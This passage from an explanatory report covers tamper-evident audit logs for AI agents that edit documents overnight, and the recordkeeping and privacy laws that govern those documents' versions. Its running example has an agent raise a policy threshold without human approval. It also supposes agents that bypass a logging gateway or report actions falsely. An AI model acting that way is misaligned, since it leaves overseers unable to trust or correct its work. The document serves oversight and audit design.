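| 2 | 2:03, the agent opened version 2 of the purchasing memo | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 2:05, the agent saved revision 240 with the 60-day threshold | a94b | 30fd |
| 4 | 2:06, the software found no human approval for the new threshold | 30fd | e852 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 so that it names version 3 of the memo. The hash of entry 2 changes from a94b to, say, 51d0, but entry 3 still contains a94b. The auditor's software recalculates the hashes and reports a break between entries 2 and 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e rather than a94b.

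Deleting entry 4 leaves entries 1 to 3 as a valid chain, since no later entry contains the hash of entry 4. The log no longer shows that an approval was missing, and it looks like the log of an ordinary night. But if the company had sent e852 to its audit firm on the morning of 11 April, the auditor would notice that the log now ends in 30fd.

A more careful forger could repair the chain by recalculating the later hashes, as in a forged Git history. Only someone who had kept the original hash, e852, would notice. A hash chain alone therefore detects only accidental damage and clumsy forgeries.

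A hash covers the exact bytes of an entry, so a program that reorders the entry's fields or writes 60 as 60.0 would set off a false alarm. Log formats therefore need a fixed way of writing each entry, and Sharif's draft requires a particular standard for this.

### Signatures

If the logging software signs every entry, a forger who changes entry 2 also needs the signing key, because entries 3 and 4 need new signatures after the repair. The agent shouldn't hold that key, but Sharif's draft isn't quite consistent about this. It recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key, but its signing instructions use the agent's key. In a rival proposal, the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries.

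Signatures can expose some false entries, such as a purchase approval that the head of purchasing didn't sign. But they don't reveal missing entries, and they don't stop a company that owns the signing key from signing one log for the auditor and a different one for the supplier.

Once an attacker controls the computer that keeps the log, the logging system can still protect the entries it wrote before the break-in, but it can't guarantee that any later entry is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) follows this principle, which dates from the 1990s.

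### Merkle trees

To check entry 2 of a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry. That is awkward if the log covers years of runs and some entries are confidential. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, so the auditor can check one entry with just a few hashes.

Zhang's PunkGo builds its tree in the same way as Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. For four entries, with H as the hash function, it works like this:

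1. Hash each entry separately: L1 = H(0, entry 1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4.
2. Hash the results in pairs: P12 = H(1, L1, L2) and P34 = H(1, L3, L4).
3. Hash the two pairs together: root = H(1, P12, P34).

The 0 or 1 at the start marks whether the hash covers an entry or a pair, so nobody can pass off one as the other. Changing, removing or reordering any entries changes the root.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry belongs to the log with a given root. For entry 2, the proof consists of L1 and P34. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get L2, combines it with L1 to get P12, combines that with P34, and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't need to see entries 1, 3 or 4.

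Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,024 (2^10) entries needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, since each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. For 10,000 entries, Zhang's proofs contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still begins with all the entries of an older one. Suppose the audit firm saved the root when the log had only three entries. That root was H(1, P12, L3), because the third entry had no partner yet. The company now has four entries and supplies P12, L3 and L4. The auditor recalculates the old root from P12 and L3, and the new root from all three. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, P12 would be different, and the company couldn't supply any hashes that produced both roots.

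In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach require an untrusted log keeper to prove that individual entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with how it looked in the past.

Zhang tested both kinds of proof on small logs. A separate program accepted inclusion proofs for all 10 entries it checked, and a consistency proof also worked after the log grew from 10 entries to 15. In another test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and edited the third of five entries directly in the database. The inclusion proof for that entry then failed against the original root. An auditor needs the original root for this check because a forger who controls the computer can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a chain.

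### Sending the hash to someone outside

The company can protect the latest hash by giving it to someone it doesn't control. The simplest way is to email it to the audit firm. A timestamping authority will sign the hash together with the time. The company could also add it to a transparency log, which is a public append-only list, or to a blockchain. None of these recipients can work out the brief's text from the hash.

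Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that uses a blockchain, but they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If both sides have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed whom to trust. The invented company probably needs only an email or a timestamp.

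The cost is small in any case. Bindschaedler and colleagues used measured usage and assumed prices to estimate that publishing 1,000 hashes would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one hash a night, the company would pay about 84 cents a year on the cheaper network or $2,500 on Ethereum.

A published hash protects only the entries already in the log, and only from changes made after the hash is sent. If the run ends at 2:06 and the company sends the hash at 9:00, anyone with access has almost seven hours to rewrite the night's entries. The software should therefore send the hash as soon as the run ends. The recipient should also ask why when a hash doesn't arrive, since a company that wants to rewrite a night's log could delay the hash.

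A hash can't restore lost entries, so Bindschaedler and colleagues treat storing them as a separate arrangement that the company and its auditor have to agree on.

Publication also lets readers detect forks by comparing what they received. Suppose the auditor and the supplier each have a log for 11 April. If the two logs produce different hashes for the same four entries, at least one reader has a false version. If one log is longer, the readers can ask for a consistency proof. Zhang points out that this method needs at least two people to compare hashes, which may never happen when one person runs an agent on one computer.

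Certificate Transparency makes comparison easier by keeping the logs public. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design in which anyone can check both the organisations that issue certificates and the logs themselves. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate. A late draft of the specification, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), says that anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and that a log that can't provide one has malfunctioned or misbehaved. The invented company could similarly give the head of purchasing a signed receipt for every approval. If an approval later vanished from the log, the receipt would show that it had been there.

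### Which technique detects which failure

| Failure | What can detect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An altered entry | A hash chain or Merkle tree, checked against an outside hash | A change made before the company sent the hash |
| An entry deleted after logging | The same, and the outside hash is essential for the last entry | A deletion made before the company sent the hash |
| An action that nobody logged | No cryptographic technique, only comparison with other records | An action that left no trace elsewhere |
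| A false entry | A signature, if the writer didn't have the right key | A false statement by someone who had the key |
| Different logs for different readers | Comparing outside hashes, with a consistency proof if the lengths differ | A fork whose readers never compare |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested most of these by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions, and created forks at ten. A plain log revealed none of this tampering. The hash chain revealed every reordering, and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed the change to the last entry, just as in the four-entry example. Adding a Merkle tree for every batch of 100 entries revealed that change too. Only publication revealed the forks, and it revealed all ten. There were no false alarms.

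These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would detect edits in practice. The simulated attacker evidently didn't repair the hash chain after editing it, or the chain would have caught far fewer edits. Also, the 10,000 entries divide evenly into batches of 100, so every entry was in a finished batch. In a live log, up to 99 of the newest entries would not yet have that protection.

### True, complete and intact are different things

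These techniques protect entries only after software has written them. If software never logged an action, cryptography cannot show that it took place, and the log will still pass every check described above.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* covers a 2025 report that Microsoft 365 Copilot could access and summarise files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers. According to heise's *AI assistant*, it also declined to assign a CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws, because when customers don't have to take any action, it reserves these for "critical" flaws.

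Logging gaps can also return after they are fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's agent-building tool failed to log in 2025. After the fix, two of them were again missing from some logs.

To find such gaps, an auditor has to compare the log with something that doesn't depend on it. This is fairly easy for edits, because the version history records them. If it contains revision 240 but the log has no run for that night, something is missing. Reading a file doesn't create a revision, so to check for missing reads the auditor would need the access log of the server that stores the memo. The company can also test its logging by opening a dummy file every week and checking that an entry appears.

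Making unlogged edits difficult is even better. If the agent can save the brief only through a gateway, and the gateway writes the log entry before it saves the text, the agent can't skip the entry. Sharif's draft requires this order for any action by a high-risk AI system that changes something outside the agent. The agent might still bypass the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on secure hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they leave that for future work and say some risk would remain.

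A log can have gaps by design, as in PunkGo, which doesn't record actions that an agent has no permission to take. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, the five forbidden ones left no entries. This keeps the log short, but an auditor might well want to know that an agent had tried to change the threshold on six nights before someone gave it permission. Zhang mentions logging rejections as a possible extension.

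When an agent runs a command, it reports the command and how it ended to PunkGo, which checks only the report's format. If the agent reports reading version 2 of the memo but actually read version 1, the entry is false but its inclusion proof is still valid. Zhang compares this to Certificate Transparency, whose logs record that someone issued a certificate but don't verify that its contents are correct. A false entry that hasn't been altered still shows who made the claim and when, which is useful in a dispute.

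An entry can also be true but lack information the auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that a check against company policy can result in compliance, violation or "undecidable". Suppose the invented company requires human approval for every change to the threshold. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries the log contains.

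When a log is missing, an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote some of the text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that builds a hidden statistical pattern into each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor with the matching keys could attribute 82% to 87% of the text (measured in tokens) to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, this fell to between 21% and 24%. The company would have to set up the method before the agents write anything, and the method can't repair an altered log or show whether an agent broke a rule.

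### What protection costs

Three log-protection systems from 2026 added very little delay, so speed is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected. The times in the table don't show which system is fastest because they cover different amounts of work.

| System | Protection | Median time per action | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, tested by Nian and colleagues | Signed hash chain | 8.3 milliseconds | Intercepting the action, checking it against policy and sending data over the network |
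| PunkGo, by Zhang | Merkle tree | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | Checking permissions, saving the entry and updating the tree |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle trees and publication | 0.05 milliseconds | Writing and hashing the entry, but not waiting for the blockchain |

A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, according to Nian and colleagues, so nobody would notice these delays in a nightly run. Agent Flight Recorder's entries took up 512 bytes each, compared with 272 for a plain log. PunkGo doesn't scale well to large logs because it loads every hash in the log to build one proof. This took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. Zhang expects loading fewer hashes to solve this.

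The tests show more about how fast the systems run than about how well their logs serve as evidence. Aegis pauses each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, but those attacks tried to make agents misbehave, not to falsify the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly simulated actions, plus 38 from real coding agents. None of the three tests involved an independent auditor investigating a real incident.

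Agent Flight Recorder has the most detailed entries of the three. Each entry has separate fields for the action the agent proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software version, and any other agent that had delegated the task. These fields make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry.

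The design leaves out the agent's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some AI providers may forbid customers from logging it. For revision 240, the auditor would learn what the agent did and which memo it had read, but not the reason it gave. A company that wants to keep the reason could store it separately and put its hash in the log.

Agent Flight Recorder can also encrypt each entry with a separate key. The company can then show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. This relies on the company's cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it.

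Tamper-evident logs still seem to be rare. Nian and colleagues found tamper evidence or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed. They rate logs from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash chain) to 3 (signed). The scale has no level for outside publication, so even a log rated 3 could lose its last entries without an auditor being able to tell.

### From principle to standard

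There is broad agreement that agents should be auditable. Auditability is one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents in a report from a May 2026 meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore. It means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Under the report's guidance, an agent's developers build the logging, and the organisation that uses the agent sets up protection against tampering.

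There is no agreed log format yet. Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. The current revision dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. There are several similar drafts, including AGTP-LOG, so a company that builds its log around one of them may have to convert the log later.

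The draft requires 12 fields in every entry:

| Purpose | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Identifying the agent and the run | Entry ID, agent ID, agent version, session ID, and a "trust level" for how well others can verify the agent's identity |
| Describing the event | Time, type of action, details, outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| Linking the entries | ID of the previous entry and hash of the previous entry |

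The draft's August revision added a field that records whether an entry was written before, during or after the edit. This helps an auditor because an entry written after an edit can't prove that anyone checked the edit first. The software could fill in this field falsely, so the draft also has an optional field for a timestamp from an outside authority. Other optional fields hold a signature, details of any human intervention, and the name of the model, which the invented company should make compulsory.

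To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing an agent's inputs and outputs in the log. The log holds hashes of them instead, so the company would have to keep the text of revision 240 somewhere else.

The draft's chains also wouldn't reveal the deletion of a whole session, because each session has its own chain and its first entry contains no previous hash. If every nightly run is a session, someone could delete the entire log for 11 April and all the remaining chains would still be valid. The draft recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate append-only system, but doesn't require it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by linking each batch to the one before, so a missing batch breaks the chain.

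Sharif also provides a way to remove an entry openly, for example when privacy law requires it. The company replaces the entry with a "tombstone" giving the date and reason for the deletion. The tombstone keeps the original entry's hash, so software can still follow the chain past it. An auditor can see that an entry is gone, but has to trust the company about the reason.

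## Which versions must be kept by law, and which may or must be deleted?

Recordkeeping laws cover particular organisations and particular kinds of record, and no general law specifies which versions of a document a company must keep. Most of the laws described here probably wouldn't apply to the invented supplier-risk brief, because the company isn't a government agency, a securities firm or an AI developer, and the brief rates companies rather than people. They are still useful as examples of how to handle drafts, automated edits and overwritten text. Data protection law, by contrast, applies to almost any company that handles information about people in Europe, and it often requires deletion.

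### When AI text becomes a US federal record

The most specific official guidance on AI text is probably the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which went to federal agencies on 21 August. It covers prompts, outputs, audit trails and software, but not privacy or the exchange of evidence in lawsuits.

Under the Federal Records Act, information in any format is a record if it meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the agency did or because the data is valuable. An employee who asks a chatbot a question doesn't automatically create a record, because the exchange may meet only the first condition.

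According to the National Archives, an AI answer that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude isn't necessarily "received", but it can be once someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. The Archives consider information "appropriate for preservation" if the agency needs it for legal or business reasons, even if no retention policy mentions it, so an agency can't avoid the Act by having no policy on AI.

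The answer depends on how the agency used the material. The guidance lists six considerations: whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or has some other legal or business need to keep it. The guidance doesn't specify how many of these are enough, and each agency must decide for itself.

| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a record |
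|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and shared or used for official purposes | Never shared or used for official purposes |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that nobody acts on |
| Audit trails | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept only to refresh an employee's memory |
| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified by it | Off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT |

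The guidance doesn't mention an agent's instruction file. If an agency's staff wrote one, it would probably be a record, because they wrote it for official work and the agent uses it every night. The commercial model that follows the instructions wouldn't be a record.

Two scenarios show how the test works. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform some questions as early research for a white paper. She turns on the audit trail in case she wants to look back at the exchange, but changes the focus of the paper. She never saves the exchange in an agency system, shares it or uses it, so it probably isn't a record.

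In the second example, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, captures that employee's trail and uses it in an investigation. The agency's filing rules require audit trails used this way to go in the case file, so this one has become a record.

The second scenario depends on the trail still existing when the investigation began. Retaining the trail had not made it a record, so by this reasoning the agency could perhaps have deleted it a week before. This is a serious gap for auditors, who usually need logs from before anyone knew they would matter.

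The guidance also doesn't directly address self-updating documents, such as a brief that an agent edits without a request. It discusses five common uses of AI, including first drafts and revisions, and in all of them a person gives the AI a task. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

### Could an agency delete last night's version?

An agency can't destroy a federal record without permission. The National Archives grant permission through records schedules, which set how long agencies keep each type of record. Two categories in the general schedule allow quick destruction:

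- A **transitory record** is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when it is no longer needed.
- An **intermediary record** is one that the agency uses to create a later record. The agency can destroy it as soon as the later record exists.

The guidance doesn't apply either category to nightly revisions, so this is inference. Suppose a federal agency kept the invented brief. The agent writes revision 213 by editing revision 212, so on a literal reading revision 212 is an intermediary record, and the agency can destroy it once revision 213 exists. If the agency did this every night, only revision 305 would be left when the auditor arrived on 15 June.

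That reading is probably wrong for revision 212. The manager relied on it to sign a contract, so it is evidence of a decision as well as raw material for the next version. According to the National Archives, the schedule depends on the finished work, and the use of AI is secondary, so an AI-written email follows the schedule for emails. By the same logic, a brief that supports a contract should follow the schedule for that contract's file. The brief is also unlikely to be transitory, because the agency may need it to meet a financial or legal obligation.

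| Revision | What happened to it | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | Nobody opened it | The agency could destroy it once 212 existed, and it may never have been a record |
| 212 | The manager relied on it | Keep it with the contract |
| 239 | It was the last to use the 30-day threshold | Keep it, at least if the brief sets policy |
| 240 | It raised the threshold to 60 days | Keep it with the reason for the change |
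| 305 | The auditor relied on it | Keep it with the audit |

Revisions 239 and 240 belong on the list because agencies must keep records of how they form and carry out basic policies. A threshold that determines which suppliers get a warning might well fall under that requirement.

If the manager signs on the afternoon of 14 March and the software deletes revision 212 at 2 a.m. the next day, the agency has less than half a day to notice that somebody relied on it. Unless someone marks the versions that mattered, the software will delete them along with the rest. Old versions of a short text cost almost nothing to store, so an agency would be unwise to apply the intermediary rule automatically, even where doing so is legal.

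### Rule 17a-4: recreating the original

US securities regulation lists the records that firms must keep. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Until 2023, a broker-dealer that kept its required records electronically had to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). The SEC adopted an alternative in October 2022, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. A firm can now instead use an editable system if the audit trail lets it recreate the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes.

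The SEC's adopting release, *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), explains the change. Many firms ran two systems, one that they updated constantly in the course of business and another that held static WORM copies only to satisfy the rule. Unless they suspected that someone had altered a record, even SEC staff usually didn't ask for the WORM copies, because the business system was easier to search. A company with a self-updating brief might likewise find that people rarely open the fixed copies until someone doubts the live text.

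The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the audit trail must contain for as long as the firm has to keep the record:

1. Every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it.
2. The date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record.
3. The identity of the individual who did so, if applicable.
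4. Any other information needed to protect the record's authenticity and reliability and to recreate the original.

The words "if applicable" are there because of automation. One commenter told the SEC that the actor is often an automated process, not a person, and the SEC confirmed that the second item covers automated actions. Each edit by a broker-dealer's agent would therefore need a timestamped entry, but there might be no individual to name. The list doesn't include the model or its instructions. A firm would have to keep those only if it needed them to authenticate or recreate the record, and a saved copy of the text would often be enough.

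Trade associations asked for a rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard sets no "specific and testable outcome". The audit-trail rule sets one, since an examiner can pick a changed record and ask the firm to produce the original. A log that contains only hashes would fail this test, as would a version history that deletes old versions before the retention period ends.

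The rule is less helpful to an auditor who needs drafts. The trail applies to the final records that SEC rules require, and not to drafts that firms wouldn't otherwise have to keep. The SEC first proposed that the trail should also allow a firm to recreate "interim iterations of the record". It removed the phrase after commenters questioned whether systems could reproduce every version and asked when the trail had to begin. The SEC said it hadn't meant to create new recordkeeping duties.

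The release illustrates this with a blotter, a broker-dealer's daily record of its trades and payments. Software may update the underlying information all day as trades come in, but the firm needs an audit trail only for changes to the daily record, because that is the record it must keep.

Suppose a broker-dealer's agent prepared a required daily record and saved it 20 times during the run. By analogy with the blotter, the first 19 saves would be drafts and the twentieth would be the record. If the agent corrected that record the following night, the firm would have to keep a trail of the correction. So the hard question for a self-updating document is when it stops being a draft. A firm can't settle this by writing "draft" at the top, because the SEC's rules determine which records it has to make and when. If a document isn't on the SEC's list, as a supplier-risk brief may well not be,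 this rule doesn't require the firm to keep any version of it.

### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that serve as safety components in some regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking or choosing job applicants. The invented brief almost certainly falls outside this definition.

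Three articles set out the logging duties. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. (The provider is roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

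Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws can change the minimum period. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 19 mentions data protection law as a possible reason for a different period.

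Six months is short for an audit. If the invented brief were covered and the company kept its logs for only the minimum period, the log of 11 April would be available on 15 June but could be gone by mid-October. Article 18 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A regulator in 2035 might therefore be able to read how a system worked in 2028 but have no logs showing what it did on a given night.

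Under Article 25, a company that buys a general-purpose agent also becomes a provider if it changes the agent's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the invented company told its document agent to start ranking job applicants, it might take on the ten-year duty as well as the six-month one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The relevant sections of the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to. The adopted text cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

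Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the duties start, the duties generally apply only after its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An agent can rewrite thousands of documents without its own design changing, so even heavy use wouldn't necessarily bring an older system under the Act.

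Even when the duties apply, logging a system's events doesn't by itself preserve the documents the system edits. Suppose a hiring agent rewrites its summary of each applicant every night. Its log might show that it updated one summary at 2:05 on 11 April, using a certain model and a new reference letter. That entry could be useful, but it contains neither the old summary nor the new one. If the applicant later complains of discrimination, the investigator will want to compare the two summaries.

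Article 12 doesn't expressly require keeping the text, though a strict regulator could argue that nobody can monitor such an agent properly without it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 12 does require the log to include the input data that led to a match. It has no equivalent requirement for a hiring agent, so a company that wants to keep the summaries has to save them separately.

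### A law about changing a policy

California's SB 53 directly regulates revisions to a document. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a policy on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must also follow the framework and review it every year.

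After a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to giving an auditor the information they want about revision 240, because it requires a stated reason for the change. If it applied to the invented brief, the company would have to explain by 11 May why it raised the threshold on 11 April. A person would probably have to approve the explanation, which would be available well before the audit.

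The rule has limits as a model for self-updating documents. It requires the new text and a justification, but not the old text or a diff, so outsiders need their own copy of the earlier version to see exactly what changed. For up to 30 days, they may also be reading a policy that the developer has already replaced.

Frequent small edits are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent had raised the threshold by one day every night. No single revision would look material, but after 30 nights the threshold would have doubled from 30 days to 60. SB 53 was presumably written for occasional revisions by people. A rule for documents that agents edit should require comparing the current text with the last version the company published and justified, so that small changes are counted together.

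### The duty to delete

An agency covered by the Federal Records Act needs permission to destroy a record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation needs a good reason to keep personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

The GDPR's principle of storage limitation requires an organisation to erase personal data, or make it anonymous, once the data has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. People can sometimes ask for erasure earlier, for example after withdrawing the consent that allowed the organisation to use their data. The organisation can refuse if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. EU rules on money laundering and crypto-assets, for example, require companies to keep certain data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.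 The exception for legal obligations doesn't cover US rules such as 17a-4.

The supplier-risk brief is mostly about companies, but it could easily contain the name of a supplier's sales contact. The audit log is even more likely to contain personal data, because it shows who approved each change. The SEC's audit trail must include the identity of a responsible person where applicable, and the GDPR covers that information.

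Suppose the invented brief has named a supplier's contact, Anna, since revision 150. She changes jobs in June and asks the company to erase her details. Someone removes her name from the live page, creating revision 306, but her name is still in the 156 revisions from 150 to 305. The company may have a good reason to keep revision 212, which it might need in a contract dispute. It would have more trouble justifying keeping her name in the other 155, or even in revision 212 if her identity has nothing to do with the dispute.

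If the company uses Git, removing Anna's name from all those revisions changes their commit IDs, so an ID noted in the contract file no longer matches any commit in the rewritten history. Because a privacy deletion looks much like a forgery, the auditor needs a trustworthy note of what the company removed and why.

An append-only log has the same problem, because deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The most relevant official advice is the *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The board adopted the final version on 7 July. The guidelines are mainly about blockchains shared by several organisations, and parts of them don't cover a chain that one organisation controls, although the board says its protective measures could be useful for any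 blockchain that handles personal data. Applying the guidelines to a company's own audit log is still an inference, but the underlying GDPR duties don't depend on the technology.

The European Data Protection Board says a company can't assume that the lifetime of a blockchain is a suitable retention period for personal data, or justify breaking the GDPR by showing that deletion is technically impossible. If nobody designed the blockchain to allow deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain". A company that keeps its only audit log on a blockchain could therefore have to destroy years of evidence to remove one person's data.

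### Keeping personal data out of the log

The board's preferred remedy is to store personal data in an ordinary database outside the chain. The chain contains only a short value that can later be used to prove what the data was. When the company has to erase the data, it deletes the database entry and leaves the chain intact.

That short value can still identify a person. If the invented company's log identified the person who approved a change by a plain hash of their name, anyone with a list of its 200 employees could hash every name and find the match. Adding a long random number, known as a salt, to the name before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. The board considers a plain hash generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It treats even a salted hash as personal data, but accepts that once the company has deleted the salt, nobody should be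 able to link the hash to a person unless the salt leaked or someone breaks the hash function.

A second remedy is to encrypt the data before logging it, then destroy the key when it is time to erase the data. The chain of hashes stays valid because the encrypted entry doesn't change. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, along with any batch key of the kind Agent Flight Recorder uses.

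The board is wary of this method. Encrypted personal data is still personal data, and destroying the key makes it unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. Someone who saved a copy of a public blockchain today could try to decrypt it with much better computers in 20 years. A private log is less risky, because the company can eventually delete the whole file.

The guidelines aren't entirely consistent about hashes. In one place, the board accepts a keyed hash (which uses a secret key instead of a salt) for putting proof of personal data on a chain when necessary, but in another it advises against recording personal data there in plain, encrypted or hashed form, because erasure and correction are so difficult. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the final version doesn't give more guidance on when encryption or hashing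 makes data truly anonymous. A company that relies on either method therefore takes some legal risk, and keeping names out of the log altogether is safer.

Erasure also limits oversight. After the company deletes the outside data or the key, an auditor can still confirm that an entry existed and that the rest of the log is intact, but can't read what the entry contained. If the company had stored all of revision 212 as a single encrypted block, erasing Anna's name would also destroy the 30-day threshold and the delivery figures.

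The company can avoid this by moving names to a separate list before it hashes or encrypts anything. The brief could then refer to "contact 17", and the list would show that contact 17 is Anna. Deleting her line from the list leaves the text of revision 212 unchanged, so its hash from March still matches. "Contact 17" remains personal data while the list exists, and possibly afterwards if other details in the brief identify her. But the company can honour most erasure requests without altering its evidence.

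Agents make this separation harder to maintain. A nightly run might copy Anna's name from an email into a paragraph of the brief, a summary on another page and a log message. The company would need software to check each revision for names before saving it, and the software will miss some. Provenance data can help the company find those.

Correcting personal data may require less deletion. The board accepts that adding an entry to cancel an earlier one can sometimes be enough, even though the mistake remains visible. If the log named the wrong manager as the approver of revision 240, a dated correction might satisfy both the manager and the auditor. In other cases, the company may have to erase the original entry.

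A retention schedule for a self-updating document has to set different periods for the text, the names and the log, preferably before the agent's first run. The company also needs a way to pause deletion, because once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve versions it could otherwise delete.

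## Which version counts in a legal dispute?

In a dispute over what someone knew, the most important version of a document is usually the contemporaneous one, which existed when someone sent a given message or made a decision. US judges recognise its value, but when old versions are hard to retrieve, they have ordered companies to find only a limited number. The leading cases concern documents that people edited, and no US court seems to have ruled on one that an agent revises every night. Applying these cases and the federal rules to the supplier-risk brief is therefore an inference.

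Suppose a customer of the invented company sues it in a US federal court over a late order, arguing that the company signed the March contract knowing that the supplier was unreliable. On 14 March, the manager emailed a colleague about the contract and linked to the brief. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents, the company produces the email and whatever version of the brief the link now opens. If that is revision 305, the customer's lawyers, like the auditor, can't see the warning that the manager saw.

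If the manager had attached the brief, the email would contain its own copy of revision 212. Many companies now send links instead, and court disputes over those links have already raised most of the problems that a self-updating document creates.

### Noom and StubHub: is a link an attachment?

*Nichols v. Noom* (2021) was a consumer class action against the maker of a weight-loss app. Noom's employees tended to link to Google Drive files instead of attaching them. The plaintiffs wanted Noom to collect its emails with Forensic Email Collector (FEC), a commercial tool that can also fetch linked files, or to write a program that did the same. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Noom's expert said that FEC kept stalling and that collecting and producing the linked documents would cost about $180,000. Noom also objected that the same file might turn up dozens or even hundreds of times,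 once for each message that linked to it.

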